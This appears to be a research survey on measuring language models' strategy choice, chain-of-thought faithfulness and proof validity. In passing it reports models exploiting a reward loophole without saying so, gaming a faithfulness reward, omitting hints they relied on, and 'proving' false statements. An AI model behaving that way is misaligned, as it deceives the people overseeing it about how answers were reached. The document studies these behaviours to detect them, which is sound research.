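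Calculating the effects separately for easy and hard questions would correctly give zero for every effect here. But to do this, the evaluator has to know which features of a question influence the model's choice of strategy.

Language models change strategy depending on the question. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models records of trials in which several variables were on or off, and asked which two variables determined the outcome under a given logical rule. A model can test every pair of variables against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and cross out the pairs that don't fit. With few variables, DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly tested every pair. As the number of variables grew, they shifted towards crossing out pairs.

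Strategy choice and accuracy also varied with the rule. Qwen models almost never crossed out pairs when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on" or its opposite, where each trial usually rules out less. Models not trained specifically for reasoning also became less accurate on these two rules as the number of variables grew. Testing pairs could therefore look like the worse method just because models used it for the harder rules.

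Adjusting for the known features may not be enough. In the best regression by Hu and colleagues, the number of possible pairs and the number of trials explained strategy choice only modestly (a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 0 means no improvement over ignoring both).

### Requiring each strategy on every question

Psychologists address this more directly with the choice/no-choice method, which Siegler and Lemaire introduced in 1997 and Luwel and Verschaffel (2008) describe in *Analysing Strategy Use in Terms of the Four Parameters of Strategic Competence*. In the choice condition, people solve each problem however they like, so researchers can see which strategies they use and how often. In each no-choice condition, people must use one given strategy on every problem. Everyone therefore uses every strategy on every problem, so a strategy can't look better just because it was used on easier problems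 or by more able people. Comparing the conditions also shows whether people choose the strategy that works best for them.

*Solving multiplication and division problems* (Fagginger Auer, 2016) reports such an experiment with 162 Dutch sixth graders. The children solved three matched sets of eight division problems. They could choose whether to write down their calculations on the first set, had to write them down on another, and had to work without writing on the third.

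| | Without writing | With written calculations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 60% right | 66% right | 6 points |
| Required | 53% right | 66% right | 13 points |

Letting children choose their strategy hid about half of the difference in accuracy between strategies. They used mental calculation more often on easier problems such as 47 ÷ 2 than on harder ones such as 308 ÷ 14, which made it look more accurate than it was. They used it on 29% of problems and scored about 64% overall. An evaluator using the free-choice results would predict that switching entirely to mental calculation would lower the score to 60%, but when the children had to use it on every problem, they scored 53%.

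The average also hides differences between solvers. Children below the national median in mathematics scored 36% without writing and 56% with it, while the others scored 68% and 74%.

### Criticisms of the method

*Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* (2009) reviewed the method twelve years after it appeared. Fagginger Auer discusses two of the review's criticisms. The first is that a broad category such as "written calculation" can contain several strategies, so people required to use it can still choose among them. In the division experiment, children told to write used long division on 11% of problems, a newer algorithm on 49% and other methods on the rest. The second is that results on a single problem are unreliable, but averaging over problems treats the problems as interchangeable.

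Narrower categories create a different problem, because not every child has learned every method. It can also be impossible to judge whether a child chose well. In 34% of cases, children got the problem wrong whichever strategy they were required to use, so neither strategy was the better choice.

Some of these problems are smaller with a language model. An evaluator can ask the same question in a new conversation each time, which avoids practice effects and removes the need for matched sets. Repeated attempts also make results on single questions more reliable. But an instruction can change more than the strategy. When Ren and colleagues required models to name a method before solving, the models declined 22.5% of the problems.

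### Giving a language model the instruction

In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a no-choice experiment. They collected 4,895 competition problems, each with a human and a model-written solution, and had a language model extract three to five strategies from each solution. A program sorted these into 30 types, such as setting up coordinates, splitting into cases or using prime factors. They gave two small reasoning models one strategy at a time, with the same prompt format and settings, and recorded whether the final answer was right.

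The most common strategies in solutions were not reliably the most helpful. Liang and colleagues measured the average gap between how common each strategy was and how well it worked as guidance, after putting both on a common scale. The gap was 0.238 (95% interval 0.214 to 0.263) for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.173 (0.154 to 0.193) for GPT-5.1. This suggests that a strategy's frequency is a poor indicator of its accuracy, even for stronger models. The gap does not measure how badly a model chooses strategies, because a model that always picked its best strategy would also show a gap.

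Their measure of use also can't serve as the share in the decomposition, because it covers only successful solutions. If a model uses two strategies equally often, with 80% and 20% accuracy, the more accurate one accounts for 80% of the model's right answers but only half of its attempts.

Giving Qwen3 8B a few strategy hints, chosen by their measured success, raised its AIME 2025 score from 67.3% to 74.0%, a gain of two questions out of 30, averaged over five runs. Hints can also give away part of the solution. One problem defines f(n) as the number of ordered ways to write n as a sum of powers of 2 and asks for the smallest n above 2013 for which f(n) is odd. A hint said that f(n) is often odd when n = 2ᵏ − 1, which leads directly to the answer, 2,047. An instruction meant to isolate a strategy should name the method and leave out any results from a solution.

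The prompt used by Liang and colleagues told models to use the strategies "as hints", so a model could ignore them. A stricter test could work as follows:

1. Run each question several times without instructions and label the strategy in each solution.
2. Run the same question in new conversations, requiring one strategy each time. Allow the model to reply that the strategy does not apply.
3. Have a judge label the strategy in each solution without knowing which one the prompt required.
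4. Calculate each strategy's accuracy on each question, along with the share of runs that complied.

To estimate the choice effect, the evaluator multiplies the change in each strategy's share on a question by the old version's required accuracy with that strategy on that question, adds the products, and averages the sums over all questions. In the example with strategies A and B, the choice effect is zero because the two are equally accurate on every question.

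### Checking that the model complied

A program can check whether a model met some requirements. For example, Hu and colleagues required DeepSeek V3 to give only its final answer, so any working in the output would have shown that it had not complied. Under this requirement, the model's accuracy soon fell towards chance or zero as the number of variables grew.

Other strategies need a judge. Liang and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks the judge whether the model executed the strategy correctly, attempted it but made a mistake, only mentioned it, or did not use it. They used GPT-5.1 as the judge on a sample of 100 problems and found that right answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with at least one correctly executed strategy. This is weak evidence that following the strategy caused the success, because a solution with a mistake is less likely to count as correct execution.

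In a no-choice test, an attempt to use the required strategy counts as compliance even if it fails. Excluding failed attempts would remove many of the strategy's failures and inflate its accuracy. Excluding runs in which the model used a different strategy could also inflate accuracy, because the model may have complied only where the required strategy was easy to apply.

Suppose a model is told to derive the answers to 100 questions. It complies on 90 and gets 63 of them right. It uses another method on the other 10 and gets 6 right. Its accuracy is 70% on the questions where it complied and 69% overall. If it had derived every answer, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 63% to 73%, depending on how many of the other 10 it got right that way. The evaluator should report that range with the compliance rate.

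The judge's strategy labels need to be checked against human labels. Hu and colleagues' judge matched the human labels on 86 of 100 responses, with a kappa of 0.76. Even a perfect judge can confirm only that the model wrote a derivation, not that it used one to reach its answer, because a model that recalls the answer can write a derivation to fit it.

### Dutch division results in 1997 and 2004

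Both the mix of strategies students used and the accuracy of those strategies changed in Dutch national tests between 1997 and 2004. *Solution Strategies and Achievement in Dutch Complex Arithmetic* (Hickendorff, Heiser and colleagues, 2009) examined the written work of 574 sixth graders from 1997 and 1,044 from 2004. Average accuracy on the four division problems that appeared in both years fell from about 61% to 43%.

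In both years, almost all schools used textbooks that taught repeated subtraction of convenient multiples instead of long division, though 41% of teachers in 2004 said they still taught long division. To divide 432 by 12, a pupil might subtract 30 × 12 = 360, then 6 × 12 = 72, and add 30 and 6 to get 36. The researchers sorted the solutions into four categories. Two coders agreed well on samples from both years, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.83. The shares on the four common problems were:

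| Strategy | 1997 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Long division | 37% | 14% |
| Repeated subtraction and similar methods | 22% | 22% |
| Answer without written working | 26% | 45% |
| Other, including skipped problems | 14% | 19% |

On these problems, more pupils in 2004 wrote down only an answer, rather than using the newer methods in place of long division. They did so even though that year's instructions reminded them more explicitly that they could write out calculations. Answers without working were less accurate than either written method in both years, so pupils had shifted towards the least accurate of the three strategies.

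All three strategies had also become less accurate. Hickendorff and colleagues estimated declines in log-odds of 0.88 for long division, 0.53 for the newer methods and 0.90 for answers without working. These declines would lower a pupil's 60% chance of success in 1997 to about 38%, 47% and 38%, respectively. The study does not give each strategy's accuracy as a percentage, so its figures are not enough to calculate the three-part split.

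Unlabelled cases, here the "other" category, can account for part of a drop in score. The researchers left this category out of their accuracy analysis because it consisted mainly of skipped problems, which count as wrong. If every answer in it was wrong, its growth from 14% to 19% explains about 3.5 of the 18 points lost.

Selection effects make the cause of the decline less certain. About 43% of the weakest third of pupils usually answered without written working, compared with 23% of the strongest third, and the analysis adjusted for general mathematical level only in three broad bands. Hickendorff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate the pupils who wrote nothing would have been with a written method, and recommend a choice/no-choice experiment to find out. They also could not tell whether those pupils had calculated, estimated or guessed.

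Later experiments support the view that strategy choice contributed to the decline. *Explanatory latent variable modeling of mathematical ability in primary school* (Hickendorff, 2011) describes a follow-up in which pupils who had chosen mental calculation did 16 points better on a matched problem when they had to write out their calculations. In the experiment reported by Fagginger Auer, children below the median gained 10 points, while those above it did no better. Hickendorff also found both changes in multiplication, where use of the traditional method on the common problems fell from 65% to 45% and every main strategy became less accurate.

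### What to report

A report on a model update should give the share and accuracy of every strategy, with intervals, and keep unlabelled solutions in a row of their own. This invented example covers 1,000 questions, with one run per version and 95% margins of error:

| | Old share | Old accuracy | New share | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 76% ± 2.6 | 75% ± 3.1 | 38% ± 3.0 | 75% ± 4.4 |
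| Interpolation | 19% ± 2.4 | 50% ± 7.1 | 54% ± 3.1 | 66.7% ± 4.0 |
| Unlabelled | 5% ± 1.4 | 50% ± 13.9 | 8% ± 1.7 | 56.3% ± 10.9 |
| All questions | 100% | 69% ± 2.9 | 100% | 69% ± 2.9 |

With the old version as the baseline, the choice effect is −9.5 ± 3.0 points, the execution effect is +3.5 ± 4.4 and the interaction is +6.0 ± 3.6. This is fairly strong evidence that the change in strategy mix lowered the score, but the execution effect could be zero. The margins are calculated as if the two versions' results were independent, but both versions answered the same questions. Resampling whole questions would account for this. The margins also leave out labelling errors, which require a separate correction based on the judge's error rates for each version.

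The evaluator should also test how much the choice effect depends on the unlabelled solutions. Here, counting each version's unlabelled solutions as either all derivation or all interpolation gives a choice effect between −7.5 and −10.1 points. If the range had included zero, the evaluator would need to label more solutions before saying whether the change in the mix had helped or hurt. If the evaluator has also run no-choice tests, they should report the required accuracies and compliance rates beside the free-choice figures, because a large difference between the two sets of accuracies suggests selection.

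## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model can write out a valid derivation without using it, because it still has access to the question when it produces the final answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how information can pass from the question to the answer either through the written reasoning (the trace) or directly. A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

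In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Researchers can test that assumption by changing the chain of thought while keeping the question the same, then checking whether the answer changes.

### Four basic tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes four such tests and illustrates them with the question "5! equals what?". In the original written reasoning, the model calculates 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120.

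| Test | What the model receives | If it still answers 120 | If it answers something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Only "5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5" | It did not need the rest, because it recalled the answer or multiplied internally | It needed the rest, or the interruption disrupted it |
| Adding a mistake | A trace in which the product is 100 | It ignored or corrected the mistake | It used the written value, if it answers 100 |
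| Filler tokens | A row of dots | It did not need the content of the trace | It needed the content, or the dots disrupted it |
| Paraphrasing | "1 times 2 times 3 …" | The exact wording did not matter | The wording affected the answer |

*Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of the work, reports that changing the written reasoning affected answers most on logical reasoning questions and least on tests of knowledge. On most tasks, larger models also depended less on their written reasoning, probably because a more capable model can answer more of the questions without it. A drop in measured dependence can therefore result from greater ability.

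### Cutting the trace short

Current reasoning models often settle on an answer long before their reasoning trace ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the final answer after every step. They found that models shift sharply, often within a single step, from temporary guesses to one stable answer. Stopping the model at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

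Only the steps before that point could have produced the answer. A model that has written x = (5 ± 5)/2 has nearly finished the problem, so later steps will make little difference. Evaluators should therefore report where in the trace the answer became stable.

If the model can give the answer before writing any steps, it did not need them. It may have recalled the answer or computed it internally. Recent models can solve increasingly hard problems without written reasoning, so an early answer is becoming weaker evidence of recall. To help separate the two explanations, an evaluator can change the numbers in the question, as in a perturbation test, and ask for an immediate answer again.

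Truncation can also expose a shortcut that the trace never mentions. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained one small Qwen model that exploited a loophole in a mathematics task and another that did not. They cut the traces at successive points, forced an answer each time and checked whether it earned the reward. The model that exploited the loophole could earn the reward with only the early part of its trace, while the other needed the full trace. The area under the curve of reward against the amount of trace kept rose sharply once the first model began to exploit the loophole, and stayed flat for the other. The length of the full traces did not reveal the difference.

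Wang, Joshi and colleagues use the model's score before training as the baseline, which suits a comparison between two versions of a model. However, a model that has learned to solve the problems internally would also earn the reward early, so a rise in the score is a reason to look for a shortcut but does not prove that there is one.

### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues turned truncation into a measure called causal importance of reasoning (CIR). For a trace of T tokens, they cut it after each token k and record p_k, the probability that the model then gives to its original final answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the whole trace:

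CIR = [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)] / T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer or anything else, so:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.1 for the first four fifths of a trace and then jumps to 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, JS(0.1, 0.9) is 0.53, so CIR is 0.8 × 0.53, or about 0.42. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token, CIR is 0. If the model derives the answer in the first fifth of the trace and spends the rest checking it, CIR is about 0.11, even though the model needed the derivation to reach the answer. So CIR may fall between two versions of a model only because the new one spends longer checking its work.

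Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace contains enough information for someone else to reach the answer:

1. A program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the trace.
2. A second model, GPT-4o mini, reads the question and the trace and gives an answer.
3. The same model reads only the trace and gives an answer.
4. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not.

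A high SR does not show that the first model used the trace to reach its answer. The first model may have recalled the answer and then written a derivation to fit it, which the second model could still follow. Yu and colleagues also call the measure permissive, because a trace can score 1 even if it omits necessary steps. A low SR is more informative because it means the trace was too vague to follow without the question.

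### What RLVR did to both measures

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and mathematics problems. Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

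To test whether the traces helped, they trained a second set of models on the same tasks with the same settings, but had these models answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote reasoning were on average 5.3 points less accurate than the models that did not. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. Low scores on both measures therefore identified tasks that a model could learn without writing out any reasoning. The comparison does not show whether the models solved those tasks with a shortcut or a sound internal calculation.

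RLVR had the opposite effect on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that these problems are hard enough that a model needs good intermediate steps. In ReasoningGym, too, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

The written reasoning can be wrong even when the model uses it to produce the answer. One MATH problem is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 3 × 3/2 = 4.5. The trained model's published trace describes a triangle with base 6 and height 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. Neither CIR nor SR checks whether the steps are valid.

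Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in how much they use their traces. When Yu and colleagues added either measure to the reward, both measures generally rose, while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. But a model can raise its CIR just by not stating the answer until the end. In one trace, a model rewarded for CIR fills two lists with unexplained numbers and then answers 557.

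### Inserting a mistake

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model follows a wrong step. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The alteration could change a number, for example, or rule out the correct option. A judge model then sorted the continuations into three groups. In a bypass, the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the mistake. In a self-correction, it points out the mistake and recovers. In error propagation, it ends with a wrong answer. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

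| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The mistakes were numerical on GSM8K and verbal on the other two benchmarks, so the kind of mistake could have caused the difference. Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations and found that the difficulty of the task mattered far more than the kind of mistake. Verbal mistakes on GSM8K spread to the answer in only 6.5% of cases, while numerical mistakes in a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard did so in 64.5%.

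The split between bypass and self-correction deserves little weight. Across four versions of the judge's prompt, the bypass rate ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% of the continuations that did not propagate the mistake. The error propagation rate was the same with all four versions, and two human annotators agreed on the error propagation label for all 500 continuations they checked.

A model that corrects itself by writing "the problem has 3, not 7" and recalculating may be deriving its answer from the new steps. Jia and Mu's conclusion that the written trace did not determine the answer if the model recovers the right one is therefore too strong for self-corrections. A model that finds a problem hard may also both rely more on its trace and be worse at noticing mistakes. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model propagated fewer errors than Gemma, which Jia and Mu attribute to training that taught it to check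 its work. If a new version of a model propagates fewer errors than the old one, it may have become better at checking rather than less reliant on its reasoning.

### Changing only the order of the steps

Truncation and inserted mistakes also change the information in the trace. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, argue that a large effect may show only that the model is sensitive to missing or false information. They shuffle the lines of the trace instead, which leaves the content of each line intact:

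score = log-probability of the answer after the original trace − average log-probability after shuffled traces

The log-probabilities are averages per token of the answer. A high score means that the answer depended on the order of the steps.

One study compared several measures as extra rewards for Gemma 3 4B and tested the trained models on five kinds of puzzle not used in training. The model rewarded for its shuffling score reached 46.8%, compared with 41.8% for a model rewarded only for right answers. A model rewarded for CIR reached 34.2%, below Gemma's 37.0% before training. This supports the concern that CIR makes a poor reward, but a measure can be useful for evaluation even if models learn to exploit it in training.

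Shuffling could give a valid derivation a low score if its steps can be done in any order. In the problem about towers of 8 cubes, for example, a solver can count the 280, 420 and 560 towers in any order before adding them. Yu, Chen and colleagues calculate the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the score shows how the original model would respond to the trace, which may differ from how the trained model used it.

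### Writing down the current equation

Nadgir and colleagues argue that how much a model relies on pattern recognition versus step-by-step reasoning depends on how much earlier text it needs to predict the next token. If a short stretch of recent text is enough, the model can learn individual steps and combine them into solutions it has never seen. It needs relatively few examples because there are far fewer distinct steps than complete solutions. In one artificial task, small models learned to reproduce over 95% of the possible traces after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them. If the next token depends on a long stretch of text, training covers only a small part of the possible combinations, and the model has to rely on overall resemblance to its training examples.

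To test this, researchers fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on 50,000 equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some copies learned to write an operation, "subtract 10 from both sides", followed by the resulting equation, −4(2x + 13) = −132, and so on until x = 10. Others learned to list the operations without writing the intermediate equations, and a third group learned to give only the answer. A program applied the listed operations to the original equation to check whether they led to the solution.

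| What the model writes | Accuracy | Right answers with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation and the current equation | 0.973 | None |
| Operations only | 0.587 | 16.6% |
| Only the answer | 0.564 | Not applicable |

Listing the operations raised accuracy by only 2.3 points over writing nothing, so these traces contributed little to the answers. Trace length alone does not explain the benefit of writing the current equation. In a second task, about who knows what in a story, models that kept a record of the current situation scored 0.866, compared with 0.438 for models that wrote a commentary of roughly similar length without that record.

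Nadgir and colleagues then interfered with the reasoning by replacing the model's chosen operation at each step, with a fixed probability, with a random one, such as dividing both sides by 5. This changes the equation but not its solution, so a model working from the current equation has to adjust its next steps. When the probability was 20%, the models that wrote the equation solved 333 problems, and interference had occurred in only 26.4% of these. The models that listed only operations solved 473, with interference in 65.3%.

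Here, robustness to changes in the question suggests that the model is not deriving its answer step by step, although in other cases it can be a sign of derivation. If each step depends on the equation before it, a strange operation adds work and chances for error, but it need not affect a model that goes straight from the original question to the answer. Nadgir and colleagues also considered whether the models reasoned step by step but skipped the random operations or silently replaced them with the right ones. They rechecked the written steps under each assumption, and neither explained the models' accuracy.

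In another test, researchers inserted an equation from a different problem into the trace. The models trained to write the equation at short intervals tended to solve the inserted equation correctly and disregard the original. This is strong evidence that these models used the written steps, but it also means they could answer the wrong question.

A model that derives its answers in writing and checks them against the question could also answer correctly after its reasoning is interfered with. Robustness to interference is therefore evidence against derivation only alongside the other findings here, that the model often gives right answers after wrong steps and that it is about as accurate as a model that writes no reasoning.

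### Restricting how far back the model can look

The equation experiments used a small model with specially designed traces. To test ordinary reasoning models, Nadgir and colleagues restricted the attention of Qwen3 14B and 32B so that each new token could attend only to the question and a window of the most recent tokens. The table shows the window that the 14B model needed to reach 75% of its normal accuracy. The control replaced the window with the same number of tokens chosen at random from the model's earlier reasoning.

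| Benchmark | Window needed | Average length of correct traces | Share of normal accuracy in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70 tokens | Over 992 tokens | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 400 tokens | Over 4,027 tokens | 2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 900 tokens | Over 6,054 tokens | 27% |

So the models could continue most of their solutions from a short stretch of recent text, as the step-by-step account predicts. The control is less convincing because scattered tokens are not readable text. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy under the control fell to 16.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the scattered tokens disrupted the model as well as depriving it of information. An unbroken passage from earlier in the trace would have been a fairer comparison.

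This test also leaves the question fully visible, so the model could still get some answers directly from it. An evaluator could check for that by removing the window altogether. The test cannot distinguish a derivation from a written shortcut either, because even a model that needs its recent text may be using it to try one candidate answer after another.

### Planted hints

Another approach is to add a hint to a question and, if the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. Anthropic published tests of this kind in 2025, using hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. According to Jia and Mu, reasoning models acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time.

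These hints may also leave the rest of the trace with little effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that most traces Qwen3 1.7B wrote without a hint had at least one step that clearly changed its expected result, while most traces it wrote with a hint had no such step.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace can omit a hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. They replaced traces that had not mentioned the hint with three dots. In many of their settings this changed over 20% of the answers, so those traces had mattered. They also separated the hint's effect on the probability of the hinted answer into two parts:

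- The direct effect is the change when the evaluator adds the hint to the question but keeps the trace that the model wrote without it.
- The indirect effect is the change when the evaluator leaves the question without the hint but inserts the trace that the model wrote after seeing it.

The professor's hint had an indirect effect clearly above zero in all three small models tested. A hint can therefore affect the answer through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention the hint. But a trace that argues for option A would make A more likely even if the model had chosen A first and produced the argument afterwards. So the indirect effect shows that the trace can change the answer, but not that the model needed the trace to reach that answer when the hint was available.

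Zaman and Srivastava also found that the more samples they drew, the more likely it was that at least one trace mentioned the hint. With 16 samples per question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. They take this as a sign that the other traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, a model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each trace, independently each time, would also mention it at least once in about 89% of cases (1 − 0.87¹⁶), so one can infer little about any single trace from this result. Their judge also had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31% when identifying traces that mentioned the hint, although their findings held when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

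In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also objects that the original hints were so simple that models could use them without writing anything. METR created 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. Some clues gave the answer directly, while others required a calculation.

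METR also distinguishes two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed standard requires only that it contain every major step from the clue to the answer. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7, the trace meets only the relaxed standard. METR examined 21,272 traces involving clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, and found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. METR used a special prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and this prompt may also have made them more open about doing so.

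The relaxed standard is often enough for an evaluator looking for a change of strategy, because a trace that meets it still shows the steps, even if the model misstates where they came from. The standard is least helpful for detecting recall. A model needs no more written work to repeat a memorised answer than to copy one from a simple clue, so a trace that never mentions recall is weak evidence that the model derived its answer.

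## Grading the derivation itself

A model can rely on its written reasoning and still reach the right answer by an invalid argument, as one of Yu and colleagues' models did when it found the area of a square by describing a triangle. An evaluator has to grade the reasoning itself to learn whether it is valid. Experts can do this, a judge model can check the solution step by step, or the evaluator can translate the solution into a formal language and have a computer check the proof. Lean is the most popular programming language for such proofs among mathematicians, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026).

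### Two flawed solutions with the right answer

Consider the question "What is the largest solution of x² = 5x?" again, with these two solutions:

- **Cancelling:** "Divide both sides by x to get x = 5. So 5 is the only solution, and therefore the largest."
- **Trying values:** "1, 2, 3 and 4 do not satisfy the equation, and 5 does. So the largest solution is 5."

The cancelling solution falsely states that 5 is the only answer. Every statement in the trial solution is true, but the values tested do not rule out a larger answer.

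In a step-by-step formal check, one program translates each step into a Lean statement, another searches for a proof of that statement, and Lean checks the proof. The graders would differ as follows:

| Grader | Cancelling | Trying values |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Right | Right |
| Expert | Deducts marks for losing x = 0 | Deducts marks for not ruling out larger solutions |
| Judge model | Should object to the division, but may accept a familiar move | Should object to the last step, but may accept it because the answer is right |
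| Lean, with each step translated faithfully | Rejects "x² = 5x implies x = 5", since x = 0 is a counterexample | Can accept every step |
| Lean, if the translator adds "x is not 0" | Accepts the division | Can accept every step |
| Lean, with only the final claim translated | Can accept a new proof of the claim | Can accept a new proof of the claim |

Lean can accept the last step of the trial solution because 5 is the equation's largest solution. The proof-search program can solve the equation properly without using the values the model tried, which fills the gap the model left. A formal check therefore detects false steps more reliably than missing arguments, unless the evaluator also compares the Lean proof with the original solution.

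### Marking by experts

Experts usually mark proofs as they would in a competition. They write a scheme that awards points, typically seven per problem, for particular parts of the argument, and mark each solution against it. As with strategy labels, at least two people should mark each solution independently, without knowing which model wrote it.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release. All the models struggled, although the leading one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched top human competitors on contests that ask only for a final answer. The best model released before the exam scored just under 5%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report from the MathArena project, which tests models on recent mathematics. Models still scored below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad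 (IMO), according to *MathArena* (2025).

Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems on the 2026 IMO, under grading that gave 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step was unproved. In the same tests, GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 to 32.0 points out of 42 when the researchers changed only the software around the model, so an evaluator comparing two versions of a model should keep that software fixed.

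The hardest current tests use research problems. For First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, so no model could have recalled the solutions from published papers. In October 2026, about 30 experts marked the anonymised proofs, scoring correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 and that ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models, solved 9. Chance could easily explain this two-problem difference.

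Kimi K3 had the highest derivation-adjusted accuracy in Ren and colleagues' comparison, but every proof from a system built on it had major errors. A model can therefore take relatively few shortcuts on short-answer questions and still fail to write a valid research proof.

Expert marking is labor-intensive. In the October test, 30 people spent two days marking at most 50 solutions, or more than one reviewer-day per solution. Experts also disagree about how much a flaw matters. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, graders in an earlier First Proof round accepted proofs with minor flaws that were probably easy to fix, and some solutions were borderline.

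### The gap between right answers and valid arguments

*Beyond Benchmarks* gives scores for several models on final-answer competitions, on USAMO proofs and on a test called BrokenArXiv. BrokenArXiv asks models to prove statements that its makers altered to be false, and a model passes if it does not claim to have a proof. The scores date from spring 2026:

| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements not "proved" |
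|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 20.8 points lower on proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns against using sets as small as the USAMO to rank models, but a difference this large suggests that final answers are a poor guide to the quality of proofs. GPT-5.4 also claimed to prove about 62% of the false statements, and any such proof must contain an invalid step. Invalid steps would be harder to notice in a proof of a true statement, because the conclusion is right.

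These columns cover different questions, so subtracting one from another does not measure how often a right answer came with an invalid argument. An evaluator can measure that by marking the working on the benchmark itself:

answer–proof gap = final-answer accuracy − share of questions with a right answer and a valid derivation

Suppose two versions of a model both answer 80% of questions correctly, but the old one gives a valid derivation for 60% of all questions and the new one for 72%. The gap between accuracy and the rate of valid derivations falls from 20 points to 8. Requiring a valid derivation is stricter than derivation-adjusted accuracy, which removes only shortcuts. It also excludes solutions in which the model attempts a real derivation but reaches the right answer because two mistakes cancel out.

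### Step-by-step grading by a judge model

A judge model can mark far more solutions than experts can. The evaluator splits each solution into numbered steps and prompts the judge to identify the first step that does not follow from the earlier ones. For proofs, the evaluator can also supply a reference solution and a marking scheme. IneqMath, a 2025 benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities, used separate judges for different faults, such as generalising from a few test values.

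To test a judge, researchers need solutions whose errors they already know. ProcessBench (2025) supplies 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads, written by Qwen and Llama models and checked for errors by people. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, instead planted errors in correct USAMO solutions, such as using a lemma without justifying it. This gave them 48 flawed solutions, which two experts marked from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones:

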